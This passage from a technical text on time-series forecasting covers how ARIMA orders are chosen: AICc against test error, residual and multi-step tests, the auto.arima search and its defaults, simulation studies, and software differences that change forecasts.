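| (3,0,0)(2,1,0)$_{12}$ | −475 | 0.3% | 0.0661 |
| (3,0,2)(2,1,0)$_{12}$ | −475 | 0.3% | 0.0645 |
| (3,0,1)(1,1,0)$_{12}$ | −463 | under 0.001% | 0.0679 |

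The model with the lowest AICc also has the lowest test error, and the one with the highest AICc has the highest. This agreement slightly overstates how well AICc predicts test error, because AICc was calculated from the full series, including the two test years.

The sizes of the gaps in AICc and test error agree much less well. The first and third models are about 1 apart on AICc and their test errors differ by 3.5%, while the third and fourth are about 8 apart and their test errors differ by only 0.3%. Because of rounding, a printed AICc gap of 1 could be anything between 0 and 2.

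Test errors can be compared between models with different orders of differencing, so the textbook also tried models with an additional first difference. An ARIMA(2,1,4)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ had an RMSE of 0.0632, and an ARIMA(2,1,3)(0,1,1)$_{12}$, the model selected automatically, had 0.0634. Both errors are within 2% of the best model's, but the forecasts from these two models settle into steady growth, while the best model's forecasts eventually stop growing.

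Two years of data hardly separate the winner from a model with both differences because the winner has a root close to 1. Its three printed autoregressive coefficients, −0.160, 0.548 and 0.568, add up to 0.956, so one root is about 0.98, close to the unit root that a first difference would impose. Its forecast of yearly growth therefore fades by only 1.6% a month. If sales are growing by 5% a year at the forecast origin, the winner projects growth of roughly 4.1% in the first year and 3.4% in the second, while the model with both differences keeps it near 5%. The forecasts are about 2.5% apart after two years. After ten years, the winner projects a total increase in sales of about 22%, compared with 65% for the other model.

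### Why a residual test does not pick a winner

None of these models passed every residual check. For the best model, the Ljung-Box test over 36 lags gave a statistic of 51 on 30 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.01. The automatically selected model also failed. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use the best model anyway, but warn that its prediction intervals may be inaccurate.

More often, several models pass, because any model that approximates the short-run pattern well enough leaves little autocorrelation in its residuals. Small failures are also hard to detect. Suppose a model with two coefficients leaves an autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag 1 in 100 residuals. A better model could use this autocorrelation to cut the one-step squared error by about 4%. The autocorrelation adds about 4 to a Ljung-Box statistic over ten lags, which averages 8 when nothing is wrong and must exceed 15.5 to reject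 the model at the 5% level. The test would usually miss the problem, much as a similar test missed most of the wrongly differenced models in Franses's simulations.

SAS's *Details of Model Selection* describes a procedure that uses the Ljung-Box test to help screen models. By default, a model passes if it has a Ljung-Box p-value above 0.05, a mean absolute percentage error below 15% over the last three years, and no strong sign of over-differencing. These limits come from Statistics Canada's X11ARIMA/88 program. The procedure then needs another rule to choose among the models that pass.

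### Choosing by errors several steps ahead

An analyst who needs forecasts twelve months ahead can compare models by their errors at that horizon. One way is to estimate each model on the data up to some month, forecast twelve months ahead, record the squared error, and repeat from the next month. Findley describes diagnostics in X-12-ARIMA, the US Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment program, that add up these squared errors for each model. The running totals often grow roughly in a straight line, even for models that are far from correct. If one model's total grows persistently faster than another's, that model is forecasting worse throughout, whereas a gap that comes from a single jump reflects one unusual episode.

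Twelve-month forecast errors measure the right thing, but with much more noise than one-step errors, because errors from forecasts made one month apart share eleven months of shocks. For a random walk, 120 twelve-month errors estimate the mean squared error about as precisely as 15 independent errors would, with a standard error of about 37% of the estimate. With 120 one-step errors, the standard error is 13%.

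Comparing two models on the same months removes much of this noise, because their errors are similar. But the corticosteroid test had only 24 errors per model, all from one origin. Even if each model's errors were independent over time and the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99, the difference in RMSE would have a standard error of about 3%, and the gap between the first and third models is barely larger.

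McElroy and Findley (2010), in *Selection between models through multi-step-ahead forecasting*, developed a formal test that uses the whole sample to compare two fitted ARIMA models with the same differencing. The test statistic is the difference between the models' estimated mean squared errors $h$ steps ahead, divided by its standard error. If the models forecast equally well in the long run, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The standard error accounts for the fact that the coefficients are estimated, and it remains valid when both models are wrong.

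The better-known Diebold-Mariano test treats the coefficients as fixed. Its usual standard error also assumes that $h$-step errors are uncorrelated beyond $h-1$ lags, which is generally true only of a correct model. McElroy and Findley point out that the simulations originally used to validate the test assumed a kind of series that cannot exist. In their own simulation of two equally accurate wrong models, with 200 observations, the Diebold-Mariano test falsely rejected equal accuracy in 6% to 7% of cases on each side at a nominal 5% level, while their test did so in about 4%.

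They then measured how often the test detects a real difference. The true process was an ARIMA(0,$d$,1), and they compared a fitted model of that form with an ARIMA(1,$d$,0). The last three columns show how often a one-sided test at the 5% level found the correct model better.

| True MA coefficient | Horizon | Extra squared error of the wrong model | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
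| 0.5 | 1 step | 5% | 6% | 21% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2 steps, $d=1$ | 2.5% | 2% | 7% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1 step | 25% | 35% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 2 steps, $d=1$ | 8% | 11% | 36% | 73% |

With 50 observations the test is little use, and even with 200 it misses a 5% difference about half the time. It usually had more power than the alternatives, but not when both models were wrong in a particular way. With 100 observations from an MA(2), it identified the better of two wrong models for forecasts two steps ahead in 9% of cases, compared with 95% for the Diebold-Mariano test. The Diebold-Mariano test did better because it ignores the uncertainty in the coefficients, which was most of the uncertainty in this case.

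McElroy and Findley also applied the test to four published series, with six choices of $p$ and $q$ and horizons of one to three steps. For 197 readings of a chemical concentration, the textbook's ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast significantly better than every other model except the ARIMA(0,1,2). For 369 daily IBM share prices, no comparison was close to significant. For 78 values of a utilities share index, the recommended model forecast significantly better than two of the others one step ahead, but not significantly better than any of them two or three steps ahead. There were 45 comparisons for each series and level of differencing, with a threshold of ±1.64, so four or five would cross it by chance if all the models were equally good.

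The fourth series, 226 readings of a chemical process temperature, has two recommended models, ARIMA(1,1,0) and ARIMA(0,2,2). The ARIMA(1,1,0) forecasts level off, while the ARIMA(0,2,2) forecasts follow a straight line indefinitely. The test cannot compare the two models because the first differences the data once and the second twice.

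## How programs choose the orders, and why they disagree

A retailer with ten thousand products cannot study the autocorrelations of each one, so a program has to choose the orders. *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) describes the best-known procedure, `auto.arima`, from R's forecast package. AutoARIMA, in the Python package StatsForecast, follows the same procedure. The result depends on the installed version of the package and on about a dozen settings, which are easy to leave at their defaults.

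### The search, step by step

The source code, Hyndman's *R/newarima2.R*, does the following for a series of $n$ observations with seasonal period $m$:

1. Set the limits. By default $p$ and $q$ can go up to 5, and $P$ and $Q$ up to 2. In short series the limits fall to $n/3$ for $p$ and $q$ and $n/(3m)$ for $P$ and $Q$, rounded down.
2. Choose $D$, which is 0 or 1, from the strength of the seasonal pattern. If there are only two cycles of data or fewer, set $D=0$ without looking.
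3. Choose $d$, at most 2, by applying the KPSS test to the series after any seasonal difference.
4. Allow a constant only if $d+D$ is 0 or 1.
5. Fit four starting models, $(2,d,2)(1,D,1)_m$, $(0,d,0)(0,D,0)_m$, $(1,d,0)(1,D,0)_m$ and $(0,d,1)(0,D,1)_m$, with a constant if step 4 allows one. In that case, also fit the second without a constant.
6. Take the model with the lowest AICc and vary it. Change $P$ or $Q$ by one, then both together, then do the same with $p$ and $q$, and finally add or remove the constant. As soon as a variation lowers the AICc, move to it and start varying again. Stop when no variation helps, or after 94 models.

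The search in step 6 takes the first improvement it finds, which may not be the largest. Suppose the best starting model for a monthly series is $(0,0,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$. The program tries $Q=0$, then $P=1$, then $Q=2$. If $P=1$ lowers the AICc by 0.1, the program switches to that model immediately, even if $Q=2$ would have lowered the AICc by 5. It may reach $Q=2$ later by another route, or it may stop before then.

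Step 2 measures how large the seasonal pattern is, and a large pattern is not necessarily an evolving one. The program splits the series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder, and computes

$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{variance of remainder}}{\text{variance of seasonal pattern and remainder together}}$$

The program takes a seasonal difference if the seasonal strength exceeds 0.64. A fixed sine wave in noise passes this threshold when its amplitude is more than about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise. The program therefore takes a seasonal difference of series with strong fixed patterns, even though monthly effects would forecast them better.

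The program also rejects candidates with a root too close to the unit circle. This protects against unstable estimates, but it removes seasonally differenced models with a moving-average coefficient near −1, which is the sign of a fixed pattern, by Bell's result. An analyst who sees only the selected model won't see that sign.

### Defaults that change the answer

The manual, R Documentation's *Fit best ARIMA model to univariate time series*, lists the settings. These matter most:

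| Setting | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Test for $d$ | KPSS | ADF, Phillips-Perron |
| Rule for $D$ | seasonal strength | OCSB, HEGY, Canova-Hansen |
| Criterion | AICc | AIC, BIC |
| Search | stepwise | every model with $p+q+P+Q\le5$ |
| Likelihood during the search | approximate if $n>150$ or $m>12$ | always exact |
| Constant | considered if $d+D\le1$ | never |
| Transformation | none | logs or another power, set by hand or automatically |

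For a single series, the manual recommends a full search with exact likelihoods. With the default settings, however, a full search can miss models that a stepwise search could select, because only the full search limits the sum of $p$, $q$, $P$ and $Q$ to five (`max.order`). For monthly data, this leaves 96 combinations of these orders, while the stepwise search can in principle reach 324. The limit excludes the stepwise search's first starting model, whose orders of 2, 2, 1 and 1 add up to six. It also excludes the ARIMA(2,1,3)(0,1,1)$_{12}$ for corticosteroid sales. An analyst who follows the manual's advice should also raise `max.order`.

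The likelihood setting changes when a monthly series exceeds 150 observations. Up to that length, the program compares models by their exact likelihoods. For longer series, it compares approximate likelihoods and then re-estimates only the selected model exactly. Extending a series from 150 to 151 months can therefore change the orders, even if the new observation is ordinary.

`auto.arima` does not take logs unless the user asks for them. On Box and Jenkins's airline series, it selects an ARIMA(2,1,1)(0,1,0)$_{12}$ for the raw numbers and the airline model for their logarithms. The first model forecasts seasonal swings that stay the same size in passenger numbers, while the second forecasts swings that grow with the level of the series.

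For short monthly series, the limits on the seasonal part come from the length alone:

| Months of data | Seasonal difference | Largest $P$ and $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| up to 24 | never | 0 |
| 25–35 | possible | 0 |
| 36–71 | possible | 1 |
| 72 or more | possible | 2 |

The defaults have also changed over the years. RDocumentation's *auto.arima* lists the defaults for version 2.13, and another RDocumentation page lists those for version 6.2.

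| Version | Criterion | Rule for $D$ | Approximate likelihood above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13 | AIC | Canova-Hansen | 100 observations |
| 6.2 | AICc | OCSB | 100 observations |
| 8.23 | AICc | seasonal strength | 150 observations |

The Canova-Hansen and OCSB tests have opposite null hypotheses, so when the evidence in a series is unclear, the same command could leave out the seasonal difference in one version and apply it in another. The package's change log, CRAN's *forecast 9.0.2*, lists further changes to the search itself in version 8.5, and the rule for series of two cycles or less in version 8.16. It also lists a bug in version 3.23, corrected in July 2012, that made `auto.arima` return an ARIMA(0,0,0) about half the time. If a study used that version but reported only that "auto.arima selected the model", readers cannot tell whether the bug affected its results.

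### Programs with a different design

X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the successor to the Census Bureau's X-12-ARIMA, takes its automatic procedure from TRAMO, which Víctor Gómez and Agustín Maravall developed at the Bank of Spain. The procedure first fits the airline model, together with any outliers and calendar effects. To choose the differencing orders, it estimates autoregressive roots and counts those close to 1, whereas `auto.arima` uses a KPSS test and seasonal strength. It then selects the remaining orders by BIC and compares the result with the airline model, which it keeps unless the alternative is clearly better.

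These design choices lead to smaller models. With 120 observations, the BIC penalty is 4.8 per parameter, and the AICc penalty is a little over 2. Fitting outliers also changes the result, because a single strike month in a sales series can create or hide autocorrelation, and `auto.arima` would use ARMA terms to model the effect.

Functions with similar names can use different methods. Rogue Wave's *imsl.timeseries.auto_arima* also looks for outliers, but its models have the form ARIMA$(p,0,q)(0,d,0)_s$. The seasonal part consists only of differencing, so the function can never return the airline model.

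### How often the search finds the true orders

In *Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (Free Range Statistics, 2015), Peter Ellis ran `auto.arima` with a full search on series simulated from known processes. He simulated 500 series at each of ten lengths, from 20 to 10,240 observations. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.5, the program chose the right terms for 29% of the shortest series and 41% of the longest. Its second most frequent choice was an ARMA(3,2). For an ARMA(3,3), it never found the true orders in 5,000 attempts.

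The experiment's design guaranteed that last result, because an ARMA(3,3) has six terms and the full search stops at five. The scoring for the AR(1) was also too strict in one way and too lenient in another. Ellis counted an AR(1) with an intercept as a miss, although the orders were right, and counting those cases as hits raises the overall rate from 35% to 41%. The check also compared only the names of the coefficients, so it would have counted an ARIMA(1,1,0) as a hit despite its unnecessary differencing.

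In the same experiment, the program also rarely recovered the ARMA(2,2), whose autoregressive and moving-average parts nearly cancel. Its autoregressive coefficients are 0.5 and −0.2 and its moving-average coefficients are −0.3 and 0.2, which leave so little persistence that forecasting the mean every time raises one-step squared error by only 5%. A program that chooses a smaller model for such a series therefore loses almost no forecast accuracy.

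Even 10,000 observations are not enough to identify an AR(1) reliably, because under AIC the program adds a useless term whenever the term raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 2. This happens by chance about 16% of the time, however long the series, and the program tries many extra terms. Under BIC, it would add a single useless term only 0.2% of the time at 10,240 observations. The approximate likelihood may also have contributed. The success rate fell from 39% at 80 observations to 31% at 160, and the package at that time switched to approximations above 100. Ellis did not test this explanation.

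Arlt, Trcka and Arltová (2017), in *The Problem of the SARIMA Model Selection for the Forecasting Purpose*, covered a much wider range of processes but gave the programs an easier task. They simulated 100 series from each of 14,641 monthly processes, with every order either 0 or 1, and allowed only those values in the search, which left 64 possible models. They compared two of their own procedures, one that minimised AIC and one that combined AIC with a score for significant coefficients and well-behaved residuals.

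The AIC search found a correct model in 66.7% of cases, and the procedure with residual checks did so in 50.6%. Both did worst near a unit root. With a non-seasonal autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, the AIC search succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 83% when both autoregressive coefficients were between 0.1 and 0.8. The procedure with residual checks did better on series that really needed differencing.

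The forecasts differed much less. Arlt and colleagues fitted models to the first 126 months and forecast the next 24. For 58% of the processes, the two procedures had average RMSEs within 1% of each other. The AIC search forecast better for 37% and the other procedure for 5%, so the procedure that found the right orders more often also tended to forecast better, but usually not by much. When the autoregressive coefficient was between 0.90 and 0.95, close to a unit root, a model with an unnecessary first difference forecast better than the correct one, as in Diebold and Kilian's simulations. Arlt and colleagues suggest the same cause, that the correct model's coefficients are harder to estimate.

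### How stable the choice is

A program can also give different orders for two series from the same process. In *Bayesian order identification of ARMA models with projection predictive inference*, McLatchie, Alonzo Matamoros and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 series of 500 observations from each of four ARMA processes and one seasonal process. The orders `auto.arima` selected varied widely. Their method first fits a large model, such as an ARMA(5,5), then looks for the smallest model that predicts nearly as well. Its choices varied much less, especially for $p$, and mostly fell within one lag of the true orders.

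In the seasonal simulation, `auto.arima` selected no seasonal terms. McLatchie and colleagues suggest that the AIC criterion may be the cause, but AICc seldom misses a sizeable seasonal coefficient in 500 observations. A simpler possible explanation is that the series had no seasonal period set, so the program never tried seasonal terms.

More stable orders only occasionally improved prediction. On 12 real data sets, the new method predicted clearly better on three: airline passengers, weekly Ansett Airlines traffic and carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. The Ansett result only just passed the threshold. On the other nine, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise, and `auto.arima` scored slightly better on three of those. The score measured how well each model predicted single observations left out of the data, so it is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

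Two methods can choose different orders and still predict about equally well. In one simulation, McLatchie and colleagues generated 200 observations from an AR(6) with coefficients that shrink at longer lags. Their method selected an AR(2) and `auto.arima` selected an AR(4), but the difference in predictive performance was negligible. Both missed the true order because the later coefficients were too small to matter.

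In a long series of $n$ observations, always estimating a useless term raises the one-step squared error by a fraction $1/n$. AIC includes the term only when chance makes it look useful, which happens 16% of the time. The estimate is then further from zero than usual, so the increase is about $3.6/n$. The average increase with AIC is therefore $0.57/n$, or about 0.6% for 100 observations. An order search can include surplus terms fairly often without making forecasts much worse, provided that it makes no other kind of mistake.

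### A test on 7,200 simulated series

*Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compares StatsForecast's automatic methods with TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google Research pre-trained on a very large collection of series and released in August 2026. It uses simulated data so that the network could not have seen the series in training. The data come from nine processes: an AR(1), an ARMA(1,1), an ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift, a seasonal ARIMA(1,0,0)(1,1,0)$_{12}$, a seasonal exponential smoothing model, a level with a sudden jump, growth that saturates, intermittent demand, and an AR(1) with changing volatility. Each process generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), and the methods forecast the next 12 steps of each series. A written protocol fixed the processes, methods and tests before the first forecast.

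The classical methods knew the seasonal period and TimesFM-3 did not. The results for the seasonal ARIMA process, in MASE, show the effect of the number of cycles most clearly:

| Months of data | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.029 | 2.284 | 1.321 |
| 48 | 1.021 | 1.014 | 1.295 |
| 96 | 1.005 | 0.886 | 1.124 |
| 200 | 1.053 | 0.886 | 1.161 |

With two seasonal cycles of data (24 months), AutoARIMA selected a seasonal model for none of the 200 series, and its error was 2.22 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, the best method at that length. With 48 months, it selected a seasonal model for all 200. With four or more cycles, it was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. It found the exact true orders for only 52 of the 200 series at 48 months, which is further evidence that forecasts can be good when the orders are wrong.

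Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that two cycles are not enough to estimate a seasonal model, and that a correctly specified model is useful only if the data are sufficient to estimate it. This is fair in general, but it does not fully explain this failure, because the seasonal naive forecast is an ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)$_{12}$ with no coefficients to estimate. R's limits for short series exclude all seasonal models, including this one, so R can never select one automatically from 24 months of data, however strong the pattern. R's version failed on the same series, and StatsForecast's behaviour suggests a similar rule. An analyst can override R's rule by setting $D=1$ by hand.

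The failure is also less severe on real data. The same study took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 observations, or the full history:

| Data used | Seasonal naive | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 24 months | 1.306 | 1.175 | 1.046 |
| Last 48 months | 1.306 | 1.019 | 0.961 |
| Last 96 months | 1.306 | 0.979 | 0.942 |
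| Full history | 1.306 | 0.939 | 0.929 |

With 24 months of data, AutoARIMA again trailed TimesFM-3, but it beat the seasonal naive forecast, which had been more than twice as accurate as AutoARIMA in the simulation. Many M4 series have a strong trend and a weaker seasonal pattern, so leaving out the seasonality reduces accuracy less. The figure of 2.22 applies to strongly seasonal series and does not show the usual loss of accuracy from having only two years of data.

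To measure how much error choosing the orders adds, Ebrahim and colleagues also fitted ARIMA models with the true orders, estimating only the coefficients. On the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's error was 9.9% to 13.9% higher than that of these models. For the AR(1), the MASE was 1.351 with known orders, 1.417 for TimesFM-3 and 1.485 for AutoARIMA, so ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 only when the orders were known. On the process with drift, AutoARIMA had the highest error of the six main methods with 24 observations, 20% more than repeating the last value, but the lowest with 200. The comparison with known orders is unreliable for the seasonal process at 24 months, because 156 of the 200 fits did not converge.

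Across all 36 combinations of process and length, TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than AutoARIMA in 11 and significantly less accurate in 9. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in a combination. AutoARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, or 1.62 without the two-cycle cases. These ratios depend on how well the other methods perform. In a version with random parameters where the classical methods had to test for seasonality, the seasonal naive forecast no longer had a known period, and the worst ratios were almost equal, at 1.58 for AutoARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell because the method it was measured against at 24 months had become less accurate, not because its own forecasts had improved.

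On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3 had the best MASE and AutoARIMA had the best squared error. About 70% of the values were zero, so MASE, which is based on absolute error, favors forecasts close to zero. A forecast of zero throughout had an even lower MASE than TimesFM-3.

AutoARIMA kept its advantage on the seasonal process when the parameters were random, leading by 21% to 26% with four or more cycles. When the data contained outliers, it led at only two of the three lengths, by 15% and 5%. This suggests that a program with outlier detection could do better on such data.

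AutoARIMA compared more favourably with TimesFM-3 at longer horizons. Excluding the saturating process, AutoARIMA's worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.41, against 1.80 for TimesFM-3. On the saturating process with 200 observations, the series had levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540 against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, though the difference was not significant.

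Programs use the stepwise search and the approximations to save time. AutoARIMA took 2.4 seconds on one processor core for a seasonal series of 96 months. At that rate, the retailer's ten thousand products would take almost seven hours. TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor, using 12 threads.

### The same orders in different software

Ebrahim and colleagues also ran the seasonal series through R's `auto.arima`. With 48 months of data or more, the average errors of R and StatsForecast on the seasonal ARIMA process differed by less than 1%. With 24 months, R's error was 2.87 and StatsForecast's was 2.28, although both follow the same published procedure. The comparison does not show whether the difference came from the selected orders or from estimation, which can change a forecast even when the orders are identical.

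R Documentation's *arima {stats}* lists three estimation methods for R's built-in ARIMA function. Conditional least squares takes the first observations as given, sets the shocks before the sample to zero, and minimises the sum of squared one-step errors. Exact maximum likelihood also accounts for the probability of the first observations. The default method uses the conditional estimates as starting values for exact maximum likelihood.

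In a very short series the two methods can disagree badly. Suppose five observations lie 10, 6, 5, 2 and 3 above a known mean of 100. Conditional least squares gives an AR(1) coefficient of

$$\hat\phi=\frac{6\times10+5\times6+2\times5+3\times2}{10^2+6^2+5^2+2^2}=0.64$$

Exact likelihood gives an estimate of 0.93, because a first value so far from the mean is much more probable if shocks last a long time. The three-step-ahead forecasts are 100.8 and 102.4. In longer series, the first observation affects the estimates less, and the two are usually close.

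Seasonal moving-average terms are an exception, because the effect of the assumed starting shocks shrinks only once per year. An error in the starting shock falls to 7% after twelve months with a non-seasonal coefficient of −0.8, but 33% remains after five years with a seasonal coefficient of the same size. Two programs that treat the start of the series differently can therefore give different seasonal forecasts, even when the history seems long enough for the starting values not to matter.

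The constant causes larger differences, which grow with the forecast horizon. R's built-in `arima` leaves out the constant once a model includes differencing. R Documentation's *Arima {forecast}* describes the option of a drift term as the main difference between `Arima` and the built-in function. If `auto.arima` selects an ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift and a colleague refits "an ARIMA(0,1,1)" with the built-in function, the rising forecast becomes flat. Copying the coefficients by hand can also introduce a sign error, because packages use different sign conventions for the moving-average terms.

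Bugs can have the same effect. According to CRAN's change log, before version 7.1 `auto.arima` sometimes applied the power transformation twice, and until version 8.13 `Arima` gave wrong forecasts for models with drift when the series began with missing values. The printed orders would have looked normal in both cases.

Finally, the optimiser may stop before it reaches the best coefficients. In Ebrahim and colleagues' study, StatsForecast's exponential smoothing had an error of 2.41 on the seasonal ARIMA series with 96 months, compared with 1.04 for R. The Python optimiser had stopped at a seasonal smoothing parameter near zero, with a much lower likelihood than R's solution.

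When a program compares many candidates, a failed optimisation can also change which model wins. Minitab's *Example of Forecast with Best ARIMA Model for a seasonal model* uses 108 months of airline passenger numbers in logarithms. The user sets one ordinary and one seasonal difference, and the program ranks the remaining orders by AICc. It selects an ARIMA(0,1,1)(1,1,0)$_{12}$, and the airline model comes far down the list:

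| Model | Log-likelihood | AICc |
|---|---|---|
| (0,1,1)(1,1,0)$_{12}$ | 243.5 | −480.7 |
| (0,1,1)(0,1,0)$_{12}$ | 237.9 | −471.7 |
| (0,1,1)(0,1,1)$_{12}$, the airline model | 213.0 | −419.8 |

The log-likelihood given for the airline model cannot be its maximum. With a seasonal coefficient of zero, the model becomes the one in the row above, so its maximum log-likelihood must be at least 237.9. Of the 34 models in Minitab's list, 18 have a log-likelihood clearly below that of a simpler model they contain. Either the optimiser failed to find the maximum, or the program estimates the coefficients by some criterion other than the likelihood it prints. In both cases, the AICc values do not compare the models at their maximum likelihoods.

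The winner might still be the right choice. The airline model has the same number of coefficients, so to beat the winner it would need a log-likelihood above 243.5, which is 5.6 more than the model without the seasonal term. That is quite possible, since adding a seasonal moving-average term to the (1,1,0)(0,1,0)$_{12}$ in the same list raised the log-likelihood by 15. R chose the airline model for Box and Jenkins's logged data, but that doesn't show which model is better for Minitab's series, which is different and has forecasts of 17 to 21 million passengers a month.

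The choice of model would affect the forecasts. The model Minitab selected, with an estimated seasonal coefficient of −0.40, bases the next seasonal pattern on only the last two years, with a weight of about 60% on the most recent year and 40% on the year before. An airline model with a seasonal coefficient of −0.6 gives the most recent year a weight of 40%, as in the January example. One unusual holiday season would therefore affect the next year's forecast about 1.5 times as much under Minitab's model.

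## A worked comparison on share prices and retail sales

In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026) tried three approaches to ARIMA on the same daily data, which were fitting a common order by hand, adding weekly terms, and leaving the choice to a program. Their main subject is Prophet, a forecasting program from Meta that adds together a trend, seasonal waves and holiday effects. They included several ARIMA models to show how much the results depend on the specification, a problem they think Prophet's standard workflow reduces.

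One series is Tesla's daily closing price from 2015 to 2024. The other is the number of items a group of stores sold each day from 2013 to 2017. Shapiro and Panvelwala took logarithms of both, kept the last year of each for testing, and fitted the ARIMA models with the Python package statsmodels. They also fitted a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Its inputs were values from up to a year earlier, the weekday and the month.

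| Model | Share prices, RMSE | Retail, RMSE | Retail, MAE | Retail, MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic: (3,1,3) for shares, (2,1,3) for retail | 0.0642 | 0.2741 | 0.2252 | 3.25% |
| (1,1,1) | 0.0641 | 0.3427 | 0.2770 | 3.93% |
| (2,1,2) | 0.0640 | 0.3503 | 0.2809 | 4.11% |
| (1,1,1)(1,1,1)$_7$ | not fitted | 0.3118 | 0.2411 | 3.55% |
| Random forest | 0.0751 | 0.2690 | 0.2307 | 3.29% |
| Prophet | 0.0980 | 0.1211 | 0.0913 | 1.33% |

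The three ARIMA orders have almost the same error on the share prices. All three use one difference, and statsmodels leaves out the constant by default when a model includes differencing, so each forecast soon levels off near the last price. The extra terms in the (3,1,3) model have little effect after the first few days.

For retail sales, the worst ARIMA model has an RMSE 28% higher than the best. The choice of error measure also matters a little, since the random forest has a lower RMSE than the automatic ARIMA model but a higher MAE.

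### Why a non-seasonal model might beat a weekly one

Adding weekly terms to the (1,1,1) model lowered its RMSE by 9%, as expected for shops. But the automatic model has no seasonal terms, and its RMSE is 12% below that of the weekly model. Shapiro and Panvelwala write that the automatic model "missed the critical seasonal structure", which is hard to reconcile with it having the lowest error of the four ARIMA models. They do not explain the result, and the published figures are not enough to choose between the several possible explanations.

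Prophet's mean squared error is 0.083 lower than the weekly model's, probably in large part because Prophet models the yearly cycle and none of the ARIMA models does. If the logarithms contain a yearly sine wave of amplitude $A$, omitting it adds $1.5A^2$ to the mean squared error of a flat forecast that settles at the wave's trough. For such a forecast, a yearly peak 1.6 times as high as the trough would account for the whole 0.083. Prophet also models holidays and changes in the trend, which may explain some of its advantage.

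If every ARIMA model misses a large yearly cycle, the models' ranking may depend on which forecast happened to settle closest to the 2017 average. If the automatic model's forecast were flat and exactly at that average, the (1,1,1) forecast would only need to settle 0.21 away from it in logarithms, which is 23% too high or 19% too low, to produce the entire gap between the two. The training data end on a Saturday that was also New Year's Eve, so the last few days could easily have pushed one forecast further off than another.

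The weekly model is also weak over long horizons. Because it uses both a first and a seasonal difference, its forecasts keep rising or falling, and if the slope is wrong by 0.01 a week, the forecast for the end of the year is off by a factor of 1.7. A flat line could therefore be more accurate, even if the model gets the weekly pattern right.

The automatic model's non-seasonal terms may also have approximated part of the weekly cycle. The optimisation may also have failed without being reported, because the printed code switches off warnings and skips any candidate that causes an error.

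Plotting the four forecasts would show whether their levels and slopes explain the ranking. Adding yearly Fourier terms to the weekly model would test the effect of the yearly cycle. It would also make the comparison with Prophet fairer, since Prophet also models its yearly pattern with Fourier terms.

### What an error in logarithms means

The errors in the table are differences between logarithms, so exponentiating them gives ratios. The automatic model's retail MAE of 0.2252 gives a factor of $e^{0.2252}=1.25$, so a typical outcome is about 25% above the forecast or 20% below it. For Prophet the factor is 1.10, and for the ARIMA models on share prices it is 1.05.

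The MAPE figures are much smaller because they divide each error by the logarithm of sales, which is about 6.9. Anyone who read the 3.25% as an ordinary percentage error in sales would underestimate the error by a factor of about seven.

A percentage error calculated on logarithms also depends on the units. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that percentage errors make sense only if the data have a meaningful zero. The logarithm of a share price is zero when the price is one dollar, which has no special meaning. Quoting the prices in cents would add 4.6 to every logarithm and reduce the (1,1,1) model's MAPE on share prices from 0.90% to about 0.50% without changing the forecasts. The MAE and RMSE of the log prices would stay the same.

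Log errors also give equal weight to equal ratios. Forecasting 400 when 500 items are sold counts the same as forecasting 1,600 when 2,000 are sold. A shop that loses the same amount of money on every missing item would lose four times as much on the busy day. Measuring errors in units could therefore rank the models differently, particularly if one is better on quiet days and another on busy ones.

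Converting the forecasts from logarithms back to units requires a choice between the median and the mean. If the log errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, taking the exponential of the forecast gives the median of sales. The mean is higher by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.274$, the automatic model's RMSE, that factor is 1.038. An analyst who added up the uncorrected daily forecasts to plan a year's stock would order nearly 4% too little on average, even if the model for the logarithms were correct. Two analysts who use the same orders and coefficients can still publish different forecasts if only one of them makes this correction.

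### One forecast origin or several

All 365 retail forecasts start from 31 December 2016, so each horizon has only one error, and the error 30 days ahead comes from a single Monday in January. The horizon also depends on the season, because forecasts for July are always about half a year ahead and forecasts for Christmas almost a year ahead. If a model does badly in December, the test cannot show whether the cause is the long horizon or the Christmas trade.

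The usual remedy is a rolling origin, which repeats the forecasts from successively later dates. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* distinguishes an expanding window, which keeps all the earlier data, from a rolling window of fixed length, which drops the oldest observations. An expanding window suits short series. The analyst must also decide whether to re-estimate the model at each origin or only update it with the new observations.

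With ARIMA, the forecaster must also decide whether to choose the orders again at each origin. Keeping (2,1,3) throughout tests that model, while repeating the search at each origin, with only the data available by then, tests the automatic procedure. If the orders came from a search over the full training period, using them at earlier origins would let later data influence the forecasts.

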